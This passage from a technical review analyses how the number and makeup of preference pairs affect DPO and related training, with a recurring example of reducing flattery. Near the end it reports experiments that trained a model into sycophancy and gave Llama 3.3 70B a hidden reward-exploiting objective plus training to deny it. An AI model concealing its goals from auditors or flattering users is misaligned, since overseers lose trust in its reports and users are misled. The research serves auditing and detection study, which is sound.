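Quadrupling the number of preference pairs changed almost nothing. Huang and colleagues conclude that their original amount of DPO data was sufficient, which seems right for this model and this source of data. But the model may have needed fewer than 5,000 pairs. The share of constraints satisfied had already risen by 8.7 points at 5,000, the smallest amount tested, and that rise could have happened within the first 300 pairs or taken nearly all 5,000. In the one-parameter model of the DPO loss, the behaviour rate passes 99% after about 376 steps, so a test that began at 5,000 would show only the flat part of the curve.

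However, DPO stopped improving well below the benchmark's maximum score, and higher scores were still possible. Huang and colleagues also tested their own variant of DPO. When the chosen answer breaks a constraint, this variant replaces the constraint with its opposite, so that the chosen answer satisfies everything in the prompt. With 5,000 pairs of this kind, the model satisfied 83.47% of the constraints. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, satisfied 89.72%.

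The line is probably flat partly because Huang and colleagues went from 5,000 pairs to 20,000 without writing new prompts. They sampled more answers from the starting model and formed more pairs from them. These extra comparisons added nothing, but the experiment did not test what 15,000 pairs about new situations would have done.

Random variation may also hide a real effect of dataset size. The variant scored 83.47% at 5,000 pairs, 82.07% at 15,000 and 83.10% at 20,000, and the 1.4-point dip has no obvious cause in the data. If the DPO runs vary by a similar amount, a real gain of one point between 5,000 and 20,000 pairs could easily go unnoticed.

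### Between 65 and 325 pairs

At the other end of the range, Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. Each prompt was the first three lines of a sonnet. The chosen answer was Shakespeare's continuation, and the rejected answer was one the model had written. They measured the results with chrF, which scores the overlap in short character sequences between the model's lines and Shakespeare's from 0 to 100.

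They first ran SFT on sonnets and then DPO on one of three sets of pairs, for up to eight passes:

| Pairs | Distinct prompts | Best chrF | Gain over the SFT model | Passes at the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65 | 41.74 | 0.28 | 4 |
| 97 | 97 | 41.94 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 325 | 65 | 41.46 | 0 | 0 |

The three rows don't form a dose-response curve, because the runs differ in more than the number of pairs. Subtracting the gains shows that the run with 97 pairs started from an SFT score of 41.75 and the other two from 41.46. The 97 pairs also came from the same poems as the SFT data, whereas the 65 and the 325 came from poems that the SFT model had not seen.

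The gains are also tiny. Feng and Yang sampled continuations from a single SFT model at the temperature they used for these results, varying only the seed. Across 20 seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.28, which equals the largest gain in the table.

The selection of scores also inflates the gains. Each score is the best result along a training run, and the starting model is one of the candidates, so a gain can never be negative. Suppose DPO had no effect and the nine checkpoints, from zero to eight passes, differed only by sampling noise. If each score came from one round of sampling, the best of nine would exceed the starting model by about 0.4 points on average, more than either reported gain. If each score was the mean of 20 rounds, the expected excess would be about 0.1. The gains of 0.19 and 0.28 would then be harder to dismiss as sampling noise, but they would still come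 from one training run each and a development set of 12 poems.

The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference-model terms, so their method may differ from standard DPO.

The second task used far more pairs, and DPO had almost as little effect. The task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Each of about 283,000 pairs had the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. DPO raised the accuracy of a fully trained SFT model from 89.87% to 90.05%, or about 73 more correct answers on a development set of 40,430. The SFT model had already learned from the same labels, so the pairs gave it no new information. Without any SFT beforehand, DPO on the same pairs reached 89.46%. The same pairs can therefore produce most of a model's ability at a task or add almost nothing to it, depending on what the model has already learned.

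### More pairs or more prompts

The run with 325 sonnet pairs used the same 65 prompts as the run with 65 pairs, with up to five rejected answers for each prompt. Feng and Yang blame the larger run's failure on this repetition, but that run also made more updates in each pass. With eight pairs to a batch, one pass over 325 pairs takes 41 updates. The smaller run reached its best score after only about 36 updates, over four passes. If Feng and Yang tested the model once per pass, as the table suggests, the larger run may already have gone beyond its best point by the first test. Either the repeated prompts or too much training would produce this result.

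*Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier report from the Allen Institute, gives better evidence on the same question because its experiments were larger. Adding pairs with new prompts improved the DPO model's benchmark performance. Keeping the 64,000 prompts of UltraFeedback and adding pairs with different answers to them produced no significant gain, and scores on reading comprehension, school mathematics and AlpacaEval fell slightly as the prompts repeated more often. The final datasets had more than 270,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and more than 330,000 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

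*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports a similar test on the Ling models. Adding repeated prompts with varied answers to the original dataset made the DPO results slightly worse, and the Ling developers now favour diverse, unique prompts. Huang and colleagues' flat line fits this pattern, since their extra pairs also came from new answers to old prompts.

Another pair on a prompt already in the dataset adds some information, because it compares two answers that no earlier pair compared. But it repeats the prompt, so it adds less than a pair on a new prompt would.

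Holding the number of updates fixed would be the cleanest way to separate the effect of new examples from that of more training, but neither Allen Institute experiment does this. Feng and Yang's results allow the comparison, though for SFT rather than preference training. On the Quora task, 20 passes over 28,300 examples take the same number of updates as two passes over 283,000. Accuracy was about 83.9% with the smaller set and 86.8% with the larger, so ten times as many distinct examples added about three points.

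For someone using 200 pairs to train a model against flattery, these results favour 200 different prompts with one pair each over 40 prompts with five. This is an extrapolation, because all the experiments measured broad quality rather than a single habit, and most used thousands of pairs.

New prompts kept helping in *Tulu 3* but stopped helping at about 100,000 pairs in *Olmo 3*. The difference may come from the starting models, the benchmarks, the learning rates or the pairs themselves. The *Olmo 3* sweep drew every chosen answer from one model and every rejected answer from another, and a model may need fewer examples to learn such a consistent contrast.

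### Why more training can lower quality

A decline after a peak is a familiar pattern in preference training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied it in reinforcement learning, where a separate reward model predicts which answers people will prefer. The standard explanation is that the reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model that optimises it too far gets higher predicted rewards while its answers get worse.

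To avoid collecting large numbers of human ratings, Gao and colleagues labelled their data with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained a second, proxy reward model on those labels, optimised against the proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score followed a regular curve whose form depended on the optimisation method and whose coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy.

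A simple formula shows why there is a peak. Let d be the distance that training has moved the model from its starting point, and suppose that real quality changes by

$$\Delta Q = a\,d - b\,d^2$$

The term ad is the gain from moving in a direction that is mostly right. The term bd² is the loss from errors in that direction, which is small near the start but outgrows the gain further out. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The signal that drives training keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

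Suppose that in 200 pairs about flattery, the chosen answers are candid and also somewhat shorter than the rejected ones. Early in training, the model becomes more candid and a little briefer, and both changes may please users. Further training keeps widening the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, and if the model can't become much more candid, it may shorten its replies until they are useless.

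DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model. The trained model's own log-probabilities, measured against the reference model, serve as the reward, and they contain errors too because they are learned from a finite set of pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO, IPO and a third pairwise method, SLiC, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Over-optimisation appeared consistently across methods, model sizes and limits on the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The researchers lacked the computing power to test larger models.

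The decline in *Olmo 3* appeared within a single pass, when the model had seen each pair only once, so repeated training on the same pairs can't explain it. Repetition can cause a decline too, and may have done so when the DPO baselines of Hong and colleagues got worse in their third pass. The best stopping point in *Olmo 3* also depended on the benchmark. A single distance d may be too far for chat and not far enough for mathematics, because errors in the training signal harm some abilities sooner than others.

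In the formula, more distinct pairs should lower b and move the peak further out, because they make the learned direction more accurate. More updates increase d. Extra answers to old prompts increase d but add little accuracy, which would explain why they gave flat or slightly falling scores in so many experiments.

Developers guard against over-optimisation by stopping training early, so the number of pairs a small project needs depends partly on when it stops. If a run with 200 pairs gives a good result and one with 1,000 gives a poor one, the longer run may only have trained past its best point.

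### What developers recommend

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for users of its models, states that DPO needs "thousands to tens of thousands" of pairs, depending on the use, and that more is generally better. It cites no experiment for this range.

The worked example in the same guide uses far fewer pairs. Its goal is to make a fictional company's customer-service assistant, built on GPT-4.1 mini, sound energetic and friendly. OpenAI generated 500 pairs, each with an exuberant chosen answer and a curt rejected one, and trained on 400 of them for two passes in batches of eight, which makes 100 updates. An AI judge then scored the tone of replies to held-out prompts from 0 to 4. The average score was 2.525 before training and rose by 0.45.

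That is about 30% of the distance to the top of the scale. The one reply that OpenAI prints from the trained model opens with a greeting and an offer to help. It is warmer than before but much calmer than the chosen answers, which use emojis and capital letters. The test was also easy, because all 500 prompts came from ten seed questions and so each test prompt had similar prompts in the training set. There was one training run, and the test set had only 50 prompts. Still, the example suggests that a few hundred consistent pairs can shift a model's tone, even though the guide advises using many more.

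The example will soon be impossible to repeat because OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, which is already closed to new users. Eligible existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 mini and every model fine-tuned from it will shut down on 14 January 2027.

The online tutorial *a smol course* recommends at least about 1,000 high-quality pairs for a specialised task, and 10,000 or more for robust results. Its advice may be unreliable, because it says that lower values of β keep the model closer to the reference model, which is the opposite of what the DPO loss implies and of what OpenAI tells its users.

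The procedure behind *Olmo 3* is more useful than any of these counts. Ettinger and colleagues trained on several amounts of preference data and compared the results, rather than assuming how much they needed. With a few hundred pairs and a small adapter, the same approach takes very little compute.

### One habit within a broad score

All these recommendations and most of these experiments concern general quality, and a curve for general quality can differ greatly from the curve for one habit. The measured effect of training also depends on the test. The model that Huang and colleagues trained with DPO satisfied a larger share of constraints on SysBench, a rise of 8.7 points. Its score barely changed on Multi-IF, another test of instruction following with different conversations, going from 66.56 to 66.66. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 87.49 to 84.31.

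Averages hide such differences. In one comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, training a 7-billion-parameter model on the preference data from the previous generation of Olmo raised its average over nine benchmarks from 51.9 to 55.5. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 23.8 to 35.2, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell by more than a quarter, from 17.9 to 12.7.

A benchmark that averages several behaviours can also rise when one of them has barely changed. In the one-parameter model, the same 50 pairs raise the rate of a fairly common behaviour by many percentage points but leave a rare one almost absent.

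The subjects of the pairs also don't reliably predict which scores will change. Ettinger and colleagues held the dataset at 100,000 pairs and filled half of it with prompts from a single domain. When that domain was code, scores on code benchmarks fell. They suggest that the two answers don't always differ in a way that relates to the subject of the prompt. A model may therefore learn nothing about flattery from a general dataset with thousands of requests for feedback, if the chosen and rejected answers flatter equally often. The relevant number for flattery is how many pairs differ in flattery, which can't be worked out from the dataset's total size.

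Results on general benchmarks may also overstate how much data it takes to change a single habit. Solving competition problems takes many skills, and preference pairs have to improve a good number of them before the score rises. Most chat models can already reply candidly when a user asks them to, so training against flattery only has to make candid replies more common. In OpenAI's example, 400 pairs changed the tone of a model's replies, which is less than 1% of the amount of data at which the AlpacaEval score peaked in the *Olmo 3* sweep.

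## Why the same number of pairs can have a larger or smaller effect

OpenAI's 400 tone pairs and the 75,000 or more pairs at which the AlpacaEval score peaked in *Olmo 3* differ in more than number. Different models wrote the answers, training changed the weights by different amounts, and the starting models had different abilities. Several groups have held the number of pairs fixed and changed one such factor at a time, and in some of their experiments the score moved by 20 or 30 points.

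### Better chosen answers

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from the 8-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model after SFT but before any preference training. They collected five answers to each prompt, graded them from best to worst with a reward model, and built DPO datasets that differed only in the grades of the chosen and rejected answers. Their larger collection used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. Each score below is the average of three runs with different seeds.

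| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| (starting model) | | 12.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen answers raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answers moved it by at most 2.9. Better chosen answers also widen the gap between the two answers, so the 10.7 points reflect both the quality of the chosen answers and the wider gap. The average reward scores let us roughly separate these effects. The chosen answers gained 4.0 units of reward from "low" to "best", and the win rate rose by 2.7 points per unit. The rejected answers lost 5.3 units from "high" to "worst", and the win rate changed by about 0.5 points per unit. If widening the gap by one unit adds 0.5 points whichever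 answer changes, about four fifths of the 10.7-point gain came from the quality of the chosen answers and one fifth from the wider gap.

Pan and colleagues also changed only the gap, by keeping the chosen answers and replacing the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 units raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. In another set, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 units raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%.

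The effect of quality also depends on the test. With a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts from the Open Assistant project, raising the quality of the chosen answers added 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. But every version of that dataset lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 74.3% to between 66.5% and 72.7%.

"Quality" in these experiments means the score from a general reward model. Such a model may score flattering replies higher, so someone training against flattery would have to grade candour separately.

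### Imitation and contrast

To explain their results, Pan and colleagues worked out which model minimises the DPO loss when the chosen answers to a prompt come from one distribution, π_w, and the rejected answers come independently from another, π_l:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. Two sets of rejected answers lead to similar models if they differ only in text that chosen answers almost never contain. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than the chosen answers it learned from.

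Their formula does allow this, though. Suppose a model is candid in 50% of its replies, and a developer has weak data in which 40% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected answers are candid. SFT on the chosen answers would pull the model down towards 40%. The odds of candour are 0.67 among the chosen answers and 0.25 among the rejected ones, a ratio of 2.7, so with β at 1 the formula gives a model that is candid in 73% of replies. With β at 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power and the model is candid in more than 99.9% of replies. A real run would stop well before this minimum, but it would still make the model more candid, whereas SFT would make it less so.

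While building Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made their model worse. The model improved when they instead trained it on preference pairs, with Qwen3 32B's answers as the chosen side and worse answers as the rejected side.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than what it already writes. In one test, DPO on pairs that differed in their number of sections with bold headings could make Llama 3.2 3B Instruct write more of these sections, even when both answers in a pair had fewer than the model already wrote. Training the model to imitate the chosen answers could not do this.

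By contrast, Pan and colleagues found that imitation could account for nearly all of the improvement. They compared SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers with a form of DPO that took its rejected answers from the model being trained and refreshed them as the model changed. The starting model scored 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2, the SFT model 35.8% and the DPO model 37.6%. They had predicted a close match because updates that lower the probability of answers sampled from the current model cancel out on average. When β is small, that leaves only imitation and a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model.

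The starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. A 23-point rise from imitation alone suggests that the chosen answers were far better than what the Tulu 3 model would have written. The Olmo 3 model had already been trained with SFT on long reasoning traces, so it had less to learn from more good answers. Even in the UltraFeedback experiment, contrast helped somewhat beyond imitation. Ordinary DPO with the best and worst answers scored 77.4% on IFEval, compared with 74.1% for SFT, and also did better on tests of knowledge and truthfulness.

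Most chat models can already be candid on request, so two hundred candid answers may contain little that is new to the model. If so, the effect has to come from the consistent difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair.

### How far apart the two answers should be

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found a much larger effect of the rejected answer. For every UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled 200 answers from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. They then picked seven answers per prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers form 21 pairs, which gave 21 datasets with the same prompts.

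Part of the experiment was repeated with 400 answers per prompt. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct after training on pairs whose chosen answer was always the highest-scoring of the 400.

| Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of the 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| Mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% |
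| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% |

The untrained model scored 23.8%. (The same table also gives 16.6%, but this is probably a copying error, since it matches the score of a different, trained model elsewhere in the paper.) The gain therefore ranged from about 5 points to 25, even though the chosen answers and the number of pairs were the same.

Xiao and colleagues report no repeated runs, but some of their datasets were nearly identical, because the answer closest to three or four standard deviations below the mean of 200 answers is usually the lowest one. Training on these near-identical datasets gave 43.1%, 43.6% and 44.1%, so differences of five points or more are unlikely to be noise, but the order of the three best rows means little.

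The range of answers explains much of the apparent conflict with Pan and colleagues. The 28.4% comes from pairs in which both answers are in the top few per cent of one model's output, and these differ so little that a model can learn almost nothing from them. No pair in the UltraFeedback experiment was that close, since even the "high" answers scored 2.3 units below the best. In the middle of the table above, where the two answers differ clearly, moving the rejected answer by two standard deviations changes the win rate by less than a point, which agrees with the small effect of rejected answers in the UltraFeedback experiment.

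The two studies still differ on the very worst answers, which lowered the score by seven points in one and helped slightly in the other. This may be because the worst answer was chosen from five in one study and from 400 in the other. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five answers falls on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 400 falls almost three below. An answer that extreme may be broken in some obvious way, and learning to avoid broken answers doesn't help a model that rarely writes them. The comparison is rough, because the five answers in the UltraFeedback experiment came from several models. Pairing the best answer with the worst gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets that Xiao and colleagues tracked, so a developer who relied on the loss would have chosen the wrong dataset.

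In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested gaps on a different scale. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score answers from 0 to 9, then ran DPO on pairs with gaps of 1, of 2 or 3, and of 4 or more. Across several benchmarks, the average score with gaps of 2 or 3 was 1.3 points higher than with gaps of 1, and 5.4 points higher than with gaps of 4 or more.

The penalty for large gaps seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that a wider gap helped a little. But they kept the chosen answers fixed, whereas the gap groups in *AIR* could also differ in their prompts. A gap of 4 can occur only on a prompt where some answers scored much lower than others. In a separate test, He and colleagues found that prompts with widely spread scores made poorer training data. If two of a prompt's five answers score four points apart, the variance is at least 1.6, which is above their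 cutoff of 1.5 for a low-spread prompt. Some of the 5.4 points may therefore reflect the prompts rather than the gap.

These results suggest that pairs about flattery work better when the rejected reply flatters but is otherwise competent. If the rejected reply is also rambling and ungrammatical, training can widen the margin between the two replies by making those faults less likely, even though the model seldom has them.

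### Who wrote the answers

He and colleagues also varied which model wrote the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. They started from the same Tulu 3 model as Pan and colleagues. In each dataset, half of the answers came from that model and half from other models.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| (starting model) | | 16.9 |
| Mixed | Mixed | 29.4 |
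| The model's own | Other models' | 23.4 |
| Other models' | The model's own | 15.9 |

In the last row, preference training left the model slightly worse than before. He et al. suggest that answers from a single model share superficial patterns, so training can distinguish chosen from rejected answers by style rather than quality. When the model's own answers are always rejected, training also suppresses its usual way of writing.

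A natural way to collect 200 flattery pairs is to have the model produce the flattering replies and a person or a stronger model write the candid ones, the same arrangement as in the last row. The DPO variant with refreshed answers also paired other models' answers with the model's own, from the same starting point, yet it tripled the win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Refreshing the answers may explain the difference. Pushes against the model's current answers cancel out on average, but a fixed set of old answers keeps pushing the model in one direction after it has moved away from them.

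Sampling both replies from the same model, and instructing it to be candid in one of them, would remove the difference in authorship. Xiao and colleagues used only the model's own answers and obtained large gains. In *AIR*, such pairs scored 2.6 points below mixed ones on average, a small loss compared with the collapse in the table.

### Several improvements at 14,000 pairs

He and colleagues finished by adding their improvements one at a time, with 14,000 pairs and the same training settings throughout. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

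| Dataset | Average score | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.03 | |
| Ordinary pairs | 40.37 | 6.34 |
| Judge scores each answer separately, not two together | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Moderate gaps between scores | 42.60 | 0.45 |
| Higher-scoring answers | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| Own and other models' answers mixed | 44.61 | 0.65 |
| Prompts with a low spread of scores | 45.68 | 1.07 |

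Ordinary pairs raised the score by 6.3 points and the changes added another 5.3, so the same number of pairs had almost twice the effect. The largest single gain came from the scoring method, which determines which answer in a pair counts as better. The smallest gains are hard to tell from chance because the table gives only one score for each dataset. Their sizes might also change if the improvements were made in a different order.

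The 5.3-point gain came without any increase in the number of pairs. A developer with the ordinary pairs might have concluded that the model needed more data to reach 45, but the experiment doesn't show that more ordinary pairs would have produced the same gain.

### Learning rate and passes

Training settings can have a larger effect than the content of the pairs. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) used ORPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,097 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. They tried three learning rates and made up to five passes through the pairs in batches of 16, for a maximum of about 340 updates.

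| Learning rate | GSM8K | Change from the starting model | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| (starting model) | 76.1% | | 48.2% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 45.6% | −30.5 | 46.4% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 68.4% | −7.7 | 48.2% |
| 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 76.9% | +0.8 | 46.8% |

Dokmeci and colleagues attribute the highest rate to the original ORPO paper. They blame the collapse on large updates, which may disrupt the precise handling of symbols that mathematics requires. But that should also hurt performance on harder problems, and MATH scores barely moved. Alternatively, the model may have started writing its answers to the easier problems in a format that the scoring software could not read.

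A developer who tried only the highest rate would have wrongly concluded that these 1,097 pairs were harmful, and one who tried only the lowest would have wrongly concluded that there were too few of them. The gain at the lowest rate was 0.8 points, which is about 11 problems out of 1,319 and comes from a single seed. SimPO, trained on the same pairs, reached 80.7% at its best setting and best pass.

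The number of pairs a method needs therefore depends on the learning rate, batch size and number of passes. In the one-parameter model of the DPO loss, the step size changed only how many pairs were needed, but the ORPO results suggest that the learning rate can also change the direction of the effect. At a learning rate that damages the model, more pairs mean more updates and possibly more damage, so adding pairs could reduce the effect at one learning rate and increase it at another. To find the smallest number of pairs that works, a developer would have to tune the learning rate separately for each number of pairs, using prompts that are excluded from the final measurement.

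DPO was less sensitive to the learning rate over the narrower range that Dokmeci and colleagues tried. With β at 0.01, raising the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁷ lowered the GSM8K score from 77.6% to 75.8% and raised the MATH score from 48.2% to 52.2%. The best setting depended on the test, although MATH had only 500 problems and each score is the best of five passes.

Some sets of pairs can be repeated more times than others before the model gets worse. Dokmeci and colleagues generated one set of 1,586 pairs with a tree search over possible solutions. A model trained on these pairs with SimPO scored 50.6% on MATH after one pass, 42.8% after two and 9.8% after three. When they used SimPO on 1,293 pairs built from deliberately varied approaches to each problem, the score stayed between 47.8% and 52.0% through all five passes. Dokmeci and colleagues suspect that the tree search produced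 conflicting preferences, whose effect accumulated with repetition.

The SFT control doesn't show how much the rejected answers contributed. All eight SFT settings (four datasets, each at two learning rates) have the same best GSM8K score, 76.7%. Eight differently trained models are unlikely to solve the same number of problems, so something other than the training may have determined the score.

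### The starting model

The same recipe can also produce very different gains in different models. Xiao and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from each of four models, used the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and ran DPO for one pass.

| Starting model | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT on public dialogues | 7.5% | 16.6% | 9.1 |
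| Mistral 7B, after SFT on public dialogues | 6.9% | 16.0% | 9.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 31.0% | 13.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 45.2% | 21.5 |

These are AlpacaEval 2 win rates. The models that were already better at following instructions gained more from the same prompts and the same number of pairs. This may be partly because the chosen answers in the pairs are also better when a better model writes them. The training settings also differed. Xiao and colleagues set β to 0.1 for Mistral 7B Instruct and to 0.01 for the other three models, and used a higher learning rate for the first model in the table than for the rest.

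Gorbatovski and colleagues studied the supervised stage more directly when they compared preference training methods. ORPO includes an imitation term so that developers can use it without a separate SFT stage, but it worked better when they ran that stage first. A model that has never learned to answer requests has to learn both that skill and the preference from the same pairs, but after SFT it only has to learn the preference.

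They also varied the amount of supervised data in that stage. Using 5–10% of it before preference training gave most of the benefit of using all of it. This percentage is of supervised examples, so it doesn't mean that 5–10% of a preference dataset would be enough. It may also be a lot of examples, since 5% of 200,000 is 10,000.

Most people with 200 flattery pairs will start from a chat model that someone else has already trained with SFT. Their results could look much better than if they had trained a base model on the same pairs, because the chat model has already had some of the training it needs.

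### The size of each factor

The effects below come from different models and benchmarks, so their order is not a ranking. "Points" means percentage points for win rates and accuracies, and score points for benchmark averages.

| Factor | Study and method | Size of the effect | Number of pairs fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of chosen answers | Pan and colleagues, DPO | 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 | Yes, same prompts |
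| Quality of rejected answers | Pan and colleagues, DPO | 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 | Yes, same prompts |
| Rejected answer nearly as good as the chosen one, or clearly worse | Xiao and colleagues, DPO | 20.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 | Yes, same prompts |
| Gap of 2 or 3 instead of 4 or more | He and colleagues, DPO | 5.4 points on average | Yes, but prompts may differ |
| The model's own answers on the chosen side instead of the rejected side | He and colleagues, DPO | 7.5 points on average | Yes |
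| Five dataset improvements together | He and colleagues, DPO | 5.3 points on average | Yes, 14,000 |
| Contrast instead of imitation | Ettinger and colleagues, DPO and SFT | Harm became improvement | Not applicable: SFT uses no pairs |
| Learning rate | Dokmeci and colleagues, ORPO | 31.3 points on GSM8K | Yes, 1,097 |
| Three passes instead of one | Dokmeci and colleagues, SimPO | 40.8 points lower on MATH | Yes, 1,586 |
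| Starting model | Xiao and colleagues, DPO | Gains from 9.1 to 21.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 | Yes, but each model wrote its own answers |
| Amount of supervised data before preference training | Gorbatovski and colleagues, SFT then preference training | 5–10% of supervised examples gave most of the benefit | Yes; only the supervised examples varied |

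## Experiments that train in one specific behaviour

Most of the results so far are scores on broad benchmarks. Someone with 200 preference pairs meant to reduce flattery needs experiments in which a developer trains a model on data targeting one behaviour and measures how often it appears afterwards. Published experiments of this kind use between a few hundred and more than 100,000 pairs, but nearly all of them tested only one number of pairs.

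### A therapy style from 50 conversations

*The Thinking Therapist* (Tahir, 2025) used ORPO to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct in Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT), a psychotherapy that tries to change how people relate to difficult thoughts rather than remove them. A larger model, Mistral Large, wrote 100 conversations between a therapist and an invented patient, and Tahir kept the best 50. These had 25 turns each, giving 1,250 replies. Each trained model then held 150 sessions with simulated patients, and a copy of Mistral Large fine-tuned on human ratings scored the transcripts.

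| Model | Fidelity to ACT | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.26 | 5.45 |
| After SFT | 22.12 | 4.72 |
| After ORPO | 29.48 | 5.76 |

Tahir repeated the comparison with models that write out their reasoning before each reply. With these models, ORPO raised fidelity by 2.69 points over the starting model (95% interval 1.40 to 3.98), or about half a standard deviation. Excluding ties, the ORPO model scored higher with 60% of the patients.

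SFT on the same conversations made the model worse, so ORPO's imitation term alone probably doesn't explain the gain from ORPO. Tahir suggests that the SFT model learned the content of the examples, while the ORPO model learned the therapist's manner.

The paper does not explain where the rejected replies came from, which makes the result hard to interpret. If the starting model wrote them, the training may have taught it to write like Mistral Large as well as to practise ACT. A judge based on Mistral Large might favour that style, although the SFT model also imitated it and got the lowest score.

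Tahir reports one trained model per condition, so the interval describes variation between patients, not between training runs. The 1,250 replies come from 50 conversations, so they cover far fewer than 1,250 separate situations.

### Pairs against sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy, for example by flattering them or giving up a correct answer when they object. Khan and colleagues (2024) used DPO on 1,000 prompts, each with a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer. They reported average reductions in sycophancy of 85% on persona-based tests and 84% on tests driven by user preferences. These figures are relative, so an 85% reduction could be a fall from 40% to 6% or from 4% to 0.6%.

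*TD-DPO* (2026) tested a variant of DPO on 3,000 samples in which the user suggests an answer that may be right or wrong. The chosen reply accepts right suggestions and corrects wrong ones, so a model that learned to contradict every user would score badly. The model trained on nine tenths of the usable samples and reached 73.46% accuracy on the rest, the best of the methods compared.

The blog post *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* used SFT on 3,236 flattering answers to factual questions to make Qwen3 8B sycophantic. It then tried to reverse the change using DPO on 3,074 pairs in which the chosen answer was honest.

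| Measure | Original model | After SFT on flattery | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sycophancy | 0.256 | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 26% | 60% | 26% |
| Flattery of bad arguments | 3% | 39% | 4% |

The training data contained no arguments to evaluate, so both the flattery and its removal spread beyond the topic of the pairs. However, the test set shared some factual questions with the training data.

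In this experiment, DPO mostly undid a change that SFT had just made. The original model's sycophancy remained, so the experiment is weaker evidence about removing a habit that a released model already has. The choice of loss may affect how well such a habit can be removed, since SimPO, trained on the same pairs and starting from the same sycophantic model, lowered the overall score to 0.176.

The DPO model also returned to flattery easily. When the author trained it on flattery again, it flattered more after five updates than the original model did after 50. Two models that show a behaviour at nearly the same rate can therefore differ in how easily later training changes it.

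Fewer pairs might have been enough. By update 50 of 193, the model ranked every training pair correctly. If the run was one pass in batches of 16, which would fit 193 updates, the model had seen about 800 pairs by then. But the post gives no sycophancy score for that point, and a correct ranking is poor evidence of changed behaviour. The pairs also reused 817 questions, with up to four kinds of social pressure for each.

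### A hidden objective

DPO can train in an unwanted behaviour as well as remove one. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B a secret aim so that other researchers could practise detecting it. The aim was to exploit supposed quirks of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate.

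They began with SFT on synthetic documents describing 52 such quirks. For DPO, they sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them with instructions to exploit the quirks. A classifier counted the quirks in each answer, and they paired the two answers that had the most quirks with the two that had the fewest. Another round of DPO trained the model to deny its objective, and confessions fell to nearly zero in 100 automated interrogations per setting.

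Sheshadri and colleagues excluded five quirks from the DPO data and tested the model on them with 100 prompts per quirk. DPO made the model exploit these quirks more often, while SFT on the same high-scoring answers made it exploit them less often than before.

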